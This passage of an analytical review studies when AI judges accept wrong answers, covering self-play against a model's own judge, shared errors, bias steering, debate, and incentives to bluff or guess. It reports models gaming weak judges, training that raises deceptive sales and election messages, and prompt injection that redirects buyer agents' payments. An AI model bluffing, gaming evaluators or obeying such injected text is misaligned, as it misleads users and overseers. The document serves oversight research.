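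Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

Gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The table applies Zhou's rates to 1,000 answers.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Correct answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Pass rate | 71.6% | 91.8% |
| Gap | 51 points | 72 points |

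For the second column, the formula gives 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.716. The error rates in that column come from the most conservative of three runs. The average gap across the three runs was slightly larger, at 73.5 points. Most of the gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so it cannot be large when a model is rarely wrong. When the Qwen3 models reasoned step by step as usual, their starting accuracy was 76 to 88%, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

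The headline figures therefore come from a deliberately weakened model. Zhou's study is also a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. The results don't show how often a leading judge of 2026 would accept these errors.

A judge can still accept most wrong answers when the gap is small. In one run with normal reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, but the gap was small because only about 16% of the answers were wrong. A small gap is therefore reassuring for someone averaging thousands of scores, but not for someone relying on the judge to reject a particular wrong answer.

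Hard tasks can also produce a large gap even when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason at length about programming problems, and about 30% of its programs passed their tests. When the same model judged the programs without running them, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones, and the gap was 27.5 points.

The gap can also grow without training. It was 20 points when the judge had a single program per problem, and 59 points when the judge chose from 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so more choice mostly gave the judge more chances to find a program that looked right.

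### Why several judges were little better than one

Zhou tested whether judges from different companies catch each other's mistakes. Zhou used the wrong answers from the main experiment and did not retrain any of the judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
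| All three agree | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |

The figures for unanimous agreement come from the same conservative run as before. Averaged over three runs, the three judges unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong answers after self-play.

Adding Qwen and Gemma to Llama after self-play removed very few wrong answers, mainly because each of them accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers. If the three judges' errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. Shared errors account for the other 8 points of the observed rate. They mattered more before self-play, when all three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected from independent errors.

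Zhou attributes the shared errors to all three judges responding to plausibility. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. In this example they do so 36.5% of the time, because most of their errors fall in the same half. Training then makes more wrong answers look convincing. A majority vote has the same weakness, because it still favours answers that look plausible to the individual judges.

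Training against the three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 85% of wrong answers afterward, up from 56%.

Larger and newer judges also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, and compared the results with human ratings. They selected the 84 errors that Jev, a typed decision model, had made with the most confidence, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had rated the same items. Of these 252 ratings, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error.

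If the judges had made their errors independently, they would have repeated about 50% of them. This estimate comes from how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. The figure is high because the judges share general tendencies, such as rating too low. More reasoning effort did not reduce the repetition, and higher-priced models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of the errors.

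Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several raters. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and the language-model judges also gave lower ratings than people did on average, so many of the shared errors may have been too harsh rather than too generous. The result is good evidence that a second judge often repeats the first one's mistakes, but little evidence about whether judges accept convincing falsehoods.

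### Answering before judging

Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own solution first. After self-play, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution, and counted the answer it was judging as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the answer it was judging throughout.

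These two figures come from only 128 questions, roughly 90 of which had wrong answers, so 1.2% is about one mistake. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports the result. The judge solved each problem without seeing the other answer, then accepted 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

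False-positive rate ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems. If it had judged answers by solving each problem and comparing results, as the prompt told it to, its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The rate should have been even lower because two wrong solutions rarely end in the same number. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so the judge was clearly not following the prompt. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer pulls the judge toward accepting it.

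The judge may also have had too little space to work through the problem. Under the ordinary prompt, it was supposed to solve the problem independently but return only an overall score, a score for the reasoning and an explanation, in at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Zhou describes the instruction to recompute as an addition to this prompt. If the output format stayed the same, the judge could not write out a solution before scoring. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems blind could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge again had 256. Part of the improvement may therefore come from working through the problem rather than from committing to an answer. In either case, a judge's verdict is weak evidence of correctness unless the judge has first solved the problem.

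Having the judge answer first fails when it cannot do the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but the gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) also reports both outcomes. On an interval-merging task, an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another, and every accepted candidate failed hidden tests. The judge accepted none when it had to answer the task itself first. On a different task, the judge's own answer was wrong, and in one run the candidates got exactly the judge's score. A candidate can win in such cases by repeating the judge's mistake.

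### Cues mostly decide close calls

If a judge relies on plausibility, an irrelevant cue should matter most when two answers look about equally good. Lukassen and colleagues' results for typed decision models fit this prediction, since most cues mainly changed verdicts that the models were unsure of. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer. Each additional 0.1 of probability that a model gave its verdict roughly halved the odds of a change.

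Whether a cue changes the verdict depends partly on how strongly the judge preferred one answer. A cue that lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 changes the verdict, but the same drop from 0.95 to 0.80 does not. For position, claimed majorities, emotional tone and citations on the worse answer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without a change of verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict changed. These shifts don't affect the result of a single comparison, but they matter when the probability is used as a training reward.

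Ordinary language-model judges and typed decision models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt led to a change, and the estimates for typed decision models correlated at 0.95 with those for the language-model judges of 2026. This may be because some pairs of answers are hard for any judge, or because the rewrites changed more than the cue.

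### What happens inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of such cues in a judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. Their judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. The cues included a note that most earlier reviewers disliked the answer, markers reading "citation needed", and a note that no human had reviewed the text. They did most of the activation analysis on Llama-3.1-8B.

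1. Record the activations for an answer with the cue and for the same answer without it.
2. Keep the pairs in which the cue changed the score by at least two points in the expected direction.
3. Compare the two sets of activations to find the direction in which the cue typically moves them.
4. Add that direction to the activations for a clean answer, or subtract it from those for an answer with the cue, and let the model finish its judgment.

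The table shows how far the scores moved when the researchers added the direction, compared with the average for random directions of the same size. The last column shows how much of the cue's effect disappeared when they subtracted the direction.

| Cue | Cue's direction added | Random direction added | Effect removed by subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed bad reviews | 3.43 points | 0.31 points | 61% |
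| "Citation needed" markers | 1.62 points | 0.21 points | 62% |
| Note that no human reviewed the text | 1.13 points | 0.18 points | 52% |

Changing the activations therefore raises or lowers the scores, depending on the direction of the change and not just its size. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between the two would be.

What the directions represent is less clear. The researchers estimated them from cases where the score changed sharply, so a direction may partly represent "give a lower score" rather than "people disliked this". To test this, they swapped in the direction for a different cue. This had less than half the effect of the correct direction, but still about three to four times the effect of a random one. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue and partly shared. The largest effect, for claimed bad reviews, came from a change at layer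 31 of 32, just before the model produces its score.

The study measures scores, not whether a judge accepts wrong answers. Most of the favourable cues had little effect. The main exception was a note, which a competitor could add to any answer, that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined". It raised Llama's average score from 5.84 to 6.61.

The prompts printed in the paper have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges were not given the question, they had little besides appearance to base a score on, and the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. The experiments show how irrelevant text can change a score through the model's internal processing, but they cannot explain why a judge fails to check the facts.

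### Do judges simply inherit human tastes?

Another explanation is that judges have learned what people like. Developers train models on human choices between answers, and people may choose an answer for its appearance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers, warns that some voters may not read both answers and may vote based on length, tone or formatting instead.

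The preferences in such data are often weak. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and length alone is not enough to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that models trained to predict human preferences may amplify slight tendencies in their training data, where people tended to prefer answers with more structure and more jargon.

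Added notes and citation markers affected the judges that Xu and colleagues tested but had little effect on human raters. Three raters compared answers with and without these cues, on a scale where 3 means that the two are equal, and their average ratings all fell between 2.96 and 3.04. The unfavourable versions of the same cues lowered Llama's scores by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But the raters had an easier task, because they compared the two versions directly and could see that the answer was otherwise the same, while the judge scored each version alone.

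The idea that judges inherit their taste from people also fits poorly with the change in how judges treat padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and the judges of 2026 penalise it, but there is no sign that people's tastes have reversed in the same way. This argument is not decisive, because developers may have changed their training data or methods.

Zhou's results are harder to explain by learned preferences, because the same Qwen model accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers under one procedure and 1.2% under another. Human preferences may still influence what looks plausible to a judge, but they can determine its verdict on a question of fact only when it has not worked out the answer.

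## When does it pay to assert a claim without knowing whether it is true?

An agent benefits from asserting a claim without knowing whether it is true when doing so gives it a better chance of winning than a hedged answer would. If the judge picks confident falsehoods more often than hedged answers, the agent does better by confidently asserting any claim, even one it knows is false, than by hedging. In experiments outside debate, training models to win over an audience often led them to make more false claims, but much of their gain with the audience came from better presentation.

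### A simple payoff model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent has a claim that it believes is true with probability p. It can state the claim boldly or give a hedged answer that commits to nothing. The judge picks:

- a bold true claim with probability t
- a bold false claim with probability f
- a hedged answer with probability h

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the expected payoffs are:

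Payoff of asserting = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Payoff of hedging = h

Asserting pays when p × t + (1 − p) × f is greater than h. Rearranging gives p × (t − f) > h − f. If the judge picks true claims more often than false ones, so that t is greater than f, asserting pays when:

p > (h − f) ÷ (t − f)

The table shows three cases, all with t = 0.9 and h = 0.5. The last column shows the payoff for an agent that thinks its claim is probably false (p = 0.2). Hedging would give that agent 0.5.

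| Judge | Assert when p is above | Payoff of asserting at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Often fooled (f = 0.6) | any value | 0.66 |
| Rarely fooled (f = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Often fooled (f = 0.6), with a penalty of 1 for each rejected falsehood | 0.43 | 0.34 |

With the judge that is often fooled, the formula gives a threshold of −0.33. No probability is below zero, so the agent should always assert. Even a false claim wins 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a hedge. With the judge that is rarely fooled, the agent should assert only claims to which it assigns a probability above 50%.

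A penalty can partly make up for a poor judge. A false claim still wins 60% of the time, but now it scores −1 the other 40%, so its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Replacing f with 0.2 gives (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43.

A worse judge requires a larger penalty, because the penalty applies only to falsehoods that the judge rejects. To deter every claim held with less than 90% confidence, the penalty would have to be about 3.6 if the judge accepts 10% of false claims (f = 0.1) and 9.25 if it accepts 60% (f = 0.6). Someone also has to establish that a rejected claim was false, because one answer always loses a pairwise contest and may have lost for some other reason.

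Real judges could fall into any of these cases. The judges in Zhou's experiments accepted from about 1% to more than 90% of wrong answers, although acceptance rates for single answers only roughly indicate f in a contest.

### Exams that reward guessing

Guessing can raise a model's score even when the grader never makes a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess has some chance of earning the point, so admitting ignorance is never the best choice.

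Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. If only correct answers count, the model that abstains scores 60 and the one that guesses scores 70, despite giving 30 wrong answers.

In the payoff model, this grader has t = 1, f = 0 and h = 0, so the threshold is zero and guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A more accurate judge lowers f, but it cannot correct a scoring rule that gives no credit for expressing honest doubt.

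Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the instructions. If c is the target, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs:

Penalty = c ÷ (1 − c)

Answering then raises a model's expected score only if it is more than c confident. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper gives 2. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example would score 70 − 30 = 40, which is lower than the honest model's score.

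The calculation assumes that the grader catches every mistake. If it instead accepts all correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a penalty of 3 meant to stop guesses below 75% confidence becomes much weaker. A wrong answer then loses only 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score when confidence exceeds 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, which is half the intended threshold.

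Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, and these graders may sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct.

WildBench is the exception to right-or-wrong grading. It uses a language model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, and judges may not follow it so literally.

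Kalai and colleagues' proof is about refusing to answer, which differs from hedging an answer. A grader that checks only correctness should ignore a hedge, as GPT-4o-mini did when it graded single answers against a reference. Right-or-wrong grading thus encourages guessing, but it does not by itself encourage a confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, arguing that training will push a model toward detailed fabrications if the reward favours verbosity and confidence over accuracy. That follows from the premise, but the judges of 2026 no longer reward padding.

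### Why two uninformed agents both assert

In a contest, the value of hedging depends on what the opponent does. Suppose two agents give different answers, neither knows which is right, and the judge cannot check them. If one answer is bold and the other hedged, the judge picks the bold one 70% of the time. If both have the same tone, each wins half the time. The table shows agent A's chance of winning.

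| | B asserts | B hedges |
|---|---|---|
| A asserts | 50% | 70% |
| A hedges | 30% | 50% |

Agents A and B each do better by asserting, whether or not the other does. Both therefore assert, and each wins half the time, just as if both had hedged. But the person relying on the verdict is worse off, because two honest hedges would have shown that neither agent knew the answer. Instead, that person sees a confident winner chosen effectively at random.

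Both agents have this incentive whenever the judge picks bold answers over hedged ones more than half the time, not only when it does so 70% of the time. The incentive is smaller when the judge's preference is weaker.

A judge that can partly check claims may remove the incentive to assert them without knowing whether they are true. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, and let t and f be the probabilities that a bold answer beats a hedged one when the claim is true and when it is false. The bold answer then wins with probability p × t + (1 − p) × f, and asserting is the better choice only if this is more than one half. Suppose each agent thinks its claim has a one-in-three chance of being true. With the judge that is rarely fooled, a bold answer would beat a hedged one only 37% of the time, so both agents should hedge. With the judge that is often fooled, it would win 70% of the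 time, so both should assert.

### What the model leaves out

The agents in this contest know equally little. Suppose instead that one knew the answer and asserted it, while the other honestly hedged. A judge going by tone alone would then pick the right answer 70% of the time. If the uninformed agent also asserted an answer, that would fall to 50%, so bluffing takes wins from competitors who know the answer.

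The payoff model also treats a hedged answer's chance of winning as fixed. That suits an answer that commits to nothing, but an agent can also hedge by putting "I think" in front of the same claim, and the judge's decision may then depend on whether the claim is true. If the bold version beats the hedged one both when the claim is true and when it is false, the agent does better by being bold, however likely it thinks the claim is to be true. GPT-4o-mini came close to this pattern in Datta and Baitalik's tests, where confidence acted as a tie-breaker.

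An opponent's rebuttal is missing as well. If it exposes a bluff, it lowers f.

Reputation may be the most important omission, because an agent that competes repeatedly can lose future contests by lying now. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true attributes, so it had to guess to add others. The researchers counted an added attribute as fabricated if the product lacked it. Competing merchants fabricated at rates of 63 to 80%, depending on the model, although they were instructed to be honest.

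The researchers then penalized fabrication. False claims led buyers to complain, which lowered the merchant's rating and, in turn, its sales. Whenever its rating fell, the merchant also received a short note prompting it to reconsider what it had been doing. Fabrication dropped sharply under these conditions, but merchants whose ratings stayed high regardless of what they wrote kept inventing attributes.

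Describing the reputation rule to the merchants was not enough to produce the same self-correcting reasoning. A rational agent would have worked out from the rule that bluffing could lose it sales, but these models seem to have needed help connecting lost sales to their own claims. The payoff model describes what an agent gains from bluffing, but it does not predict that a language model will notice that payoff.

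### Training models to win an audience

Models can also learn to exploit an audience without deliberate calculation, if training reinforces whichever outputs win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this in sales, elections and social media with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

1. The model receives a real product description, candidate biography or news article, with instructions to stay truthful.
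2. It writes two competing messages about it, such as two sales pitches.
3. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different life stories. Each says what they think of the messages and picks one.
4. Training makes the message that most of them preferred more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
5. The trained model competes with the original on new material, and GPT-4o checks the messages of both for false or misleading content.

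The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. False content means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
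| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. Some of it was the kind of claim that the payoff model describes. For example, when a product description did not say what a watch case was made of, the original model did not mention the material, but the trained one advertised "soft and flexible silicone". The case may well be silicone, but the model had no evidence for it.

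The figures in El and Zou's abstract make the link between performance and deception look closer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods, and the method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

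The 14.0% rise is also relative to a very low rate, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The evidence from Qwen on social media is much stronger, because the rate nearly tripled and hardly varied between checks.

### How much of the gain came from false claims?

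GPT-4o found no false claims in most winning messages, which limits how much the false ones can have contributed. Even if every false message from the trained Llama won its comparison, and won only because it was false, those messages would account for at most 2.6 of Llama's 5.9 points in sales. By the same reasoning, false messages would account for at most 4.8 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media. The rest must come from something else, such as a more appealing style or a better choice of facts.

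This limit depends on GPT-4o finding the false claims. El and Zou checked only 20 of its verdicts on sales pitches by hand and disagreed with two. In elections, false statements were common enough to account, in principle, for the whole gain.

False content and success also did not always rise together. After training on an audience's choices, Llama won more often on social media even though its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but gained almost nothing in sales. Such training can evidently teach a model to write better without making more false claims.

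The trained models again won more often when the audience was described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. Training therefore seems to raise win rates more reliably than it increases harm.

People chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to its win rate with simulated buyers. This shows that the better pitches also persuaded people, but not that the false claims helped. Researchers could measure the effect of those claims by removing them from the winning messages and running the comparisons again.

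### False credentials in a simulated market

Microsoft researchers tested false claims more directly by writing them into sellers' descriptions. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), language models act as buyers and sellers in simulated markets for Mexican food and building contractors. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each buying agent is told to find the cheapest business that meets all of its customer's requirements. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

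For the control, a restaurant has an ordinary description of its "bold and vibrant flavors". The researchers then added different kinds of manipulation:

- **False credentials**, such as a place in the Michelin Guide and a James Beard Award nomination
- **False social proof**, such as "50,000+ satisfied customers" and an invented review
- **Scare tactics**, such as a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants
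- **Prompt injection**, which is text disguised as a system instruction, telling the buying agent to choose this restaurant

The researchers measured how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly stable, typically sending it fewer than one payment in three, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several tactics. False credentials and social proof clearly increased payments from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, and prompt injection often redirected all of a vulnerable model's payments.

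An agent can resist a false credential without detecting that it is false. The buying agents had to match a menu, amenities and a price, so an award was irrelevant to their task even if it was real. Sonnet 4.5 may simply have followed its instructions more closely than Qwen3-4B did. If the customer had asked for the best restaurant in town, an award would have been relevant, and an agent that couldn't check it would have had much more reason to believe it.

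The vulnerable models' payments do not isolate the effect of the false claims either, because the manipulative descriptions also use capital letters and exclamation marks and are longer than the control. A fair comparison would use a description with the same style and length but no false claim.

How quickly sellers replied mattered more than anything else the researchers measured about them. Buying agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, always took the first offer in some conditions. A seller facing such a buyer would gain more from replying quickly than from falsely claiming an award.

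Bansal and colleagues did not let the agents learn from earlier purchases. A deceived customer could not leave a bad review or avoid the restaurant next time, so these markets leave out the later consequences of deception, which is also the payoff model's main omission.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

How often a claim wins may not show how strong it is, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measured a claim's strength by the price increase needed to offset it. They showed a shopping agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

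| Model | "Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "#1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% |

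With GPT-4o as the judge, a seller could charge about 13% more for headphones by mentioning 10,000 customers. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" allowed an increase of only 1.3%, and "A popular choice" 0.7%. Inflating the number is easy, so a seller who expects no one to check it has a clear reason to exaggerate.

Claude Sonnet took the claims into account despite its low figures. At equal prices it usually chose the product with the expert recommendation, as every model in the table did, but it switched as soon as that product cost slightly more. A judge comparing arguments has no price difference to weigh against a claim, so Claude could be easier to sway there than these figures suggest.

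The researchers stipulated that every claim was true, so they did not test false claims. But the agents could not check the claims, and a false one with the same wording would have looked identical to them. This makes t and f equal in the payoff model. When the prices were the same, GPT-4o chose the product with 10,000 customers in all 144 trials, so a seller that invented the number would have won every time.

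Buecheler and colleagues also separated the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of adding any sentence. A neutral sentence was worth 2.0% to GPT-4o. When the other product had a neutral sentence of the same length, the claim about 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6%, so most of its value came from its content.

A seller dealing with GPT-4o could gain as much by rewording a true statement as by falsely claiming to have 100,000 customers. When one product was described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", GPT-4o paid up to 22.3% more for the positive wording of the same fact. Claude Sonnet paid up to 7.6% more, while Llama-3.3-70B and Jev paid nothing extra.

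## Can a debater defending a falsehood win over a judge?

A debater defending a falsehood can win over a judge even when an opponent responds. An opponent helps most when it gives the judge new information, such as evidence from a text the judge cannot see or a specific error the judge can check. It helps much less when the judge already knows the subject or accepts arguments without checking them.

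In a debate, two models defend different answers to the same question, and a judge decides the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this protocol in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) so that people or weaker models could supervise systems that know more than they do. The judge only has to decide which side is defending the right answer, not find that answer alone. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. An unsupported claim gives the opponent something to attack, and the opponent has an incentive to look for the flaw.

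Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone and the judge may question it. In the standard version, they assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose. The standard version can make debate look better than it is, because it forces the consultant to defend falsehoods it might not have chosen.

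In the experiments below, researchers prompted the debaters to argue but did not train them to win.

### Why competition alone does not guarantee honesty

A debater's reward depends on the verdict, not on the truth. In game theory, a contest like this is called cheap talk, because sending a message costs nothing whether it is true or false. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe what an ideal judge should learn from each message:

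Log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + evidence from A + evidence from B

Evidence from a message = log[P(message if the claim is true) ÷ P(message if the claim is false)]

Suppose the judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If its defender would call it "beyond dispute" whether or not it was true, the judge should ignore the phrase. But if the defender can produce a worked proof for 60% of true claims and only 10% of false ones, a proof is six times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and seeing one should raise the judge's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 86%.

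The rules of debate do not force the debaters to send informative messages. If the judge ignores them, they gain nothing by being informative, and the judge is right to ignore them if they are uninformative. In this worst case, an ideal judge does no better with a debate than without one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have found informative debates, so this result shows only that competition does not guarantee them.

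Real judges can do worse than the ideal one, because an empty message may still sway them. In the same study, models looked for mistakes in other models' responses. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better debater working alone, on a measure that penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

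A collaborative version of debate, which asks debaters to concede correct points and supply missing evidence, did better. But the theoretical argument for it assumes that both debaters want to inform the judge, and a debater who is competing to win may not.

### A confident falsehood against a neutral explanation

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had the same language model play two debaters and a judge on questions from TruthfulQA. One debater received the correct answer and had to explain it objectively, without trying to persuade. The other received a wrong answer and had to defend it forcefully and emotionally, with no hint of doubt. Each spoke once without seeing the other's argument. The judge then picked the answer it considered correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters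 and set length limits from 30 to 300 words.

They define the override rate as the share of verdicts in which the falsehood wins. They then weight each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one:

Weighted override rate = (total confidence in verdicts for the falsehood) ÷ (total confidence in all verdicts)

Confidence here is the judge's own rating, scaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Suppose the falsehood wins three of ten contests, and the judge's confidence is 0.74 in each of those verdicts but only 0.40 in each of the seven correct ones. The override rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 44%. If the judge were equally confident in every verdict, both would be 30%.

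Agarwal and Khanna chart the weighted rate but do not list its values or report the plain override rate. Their results therefore show that judges sometimes endorsed falsehoods with confidence, but not how often the falsehood won. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers could run to 90 or 120 words. With more words, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead while Phi-4 14B stayed relatively resistant.

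The experiment does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because the judges never chose between the same two answers without the rhetoric. One question asks which "Real" club with a white and black kit helped to found Spain's football league. The correct answer is Real Unión, but the persuader argues for "the legendary club, Real Madrid". A small model that has never learned about Real Unión might choose Real Madrid without any persuasion. In tests by Yin and colleagues, newer and larger judges also rejected most of the confident falsehoods from TruthfulQA.

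The contest also had no rebuttal, the part of debate that is supposed to protect the truth. The truthful side could not reply and was instructed not to persuade. An opponent trying to win could have asked why a club with an all-white kit fits a question about white and black.

### Debate helps a judge who cannot see the evidence

The best early evidence for debate comes from reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a passage that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain that debate can beat consultancy in this setting because the debaters give the judge evidence from the passage. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

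Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy in that study. The models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. A passage that supports one answer gives the debater defending it better material.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to the summary in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), weak judges did better with a debate than when answering alone if the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. The results were mixed on tasks without hidden evidence.

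In most contests between agents, the judge probably sees only part of the relevant material. It may see both proposals in full, for example, but not the files, searches or experiments behind them. An opponent with access to the same files can quote the line that contradicts a claim. Without that access, it can only call the claim doubtful.

### A critic must know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied what an opponent adds when the judge can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

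1. A stronger model, the proposer, solves the problem.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. Both argue for their positions over two rounds.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, and the researchers compare its verdict with the true result.

In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every solution.

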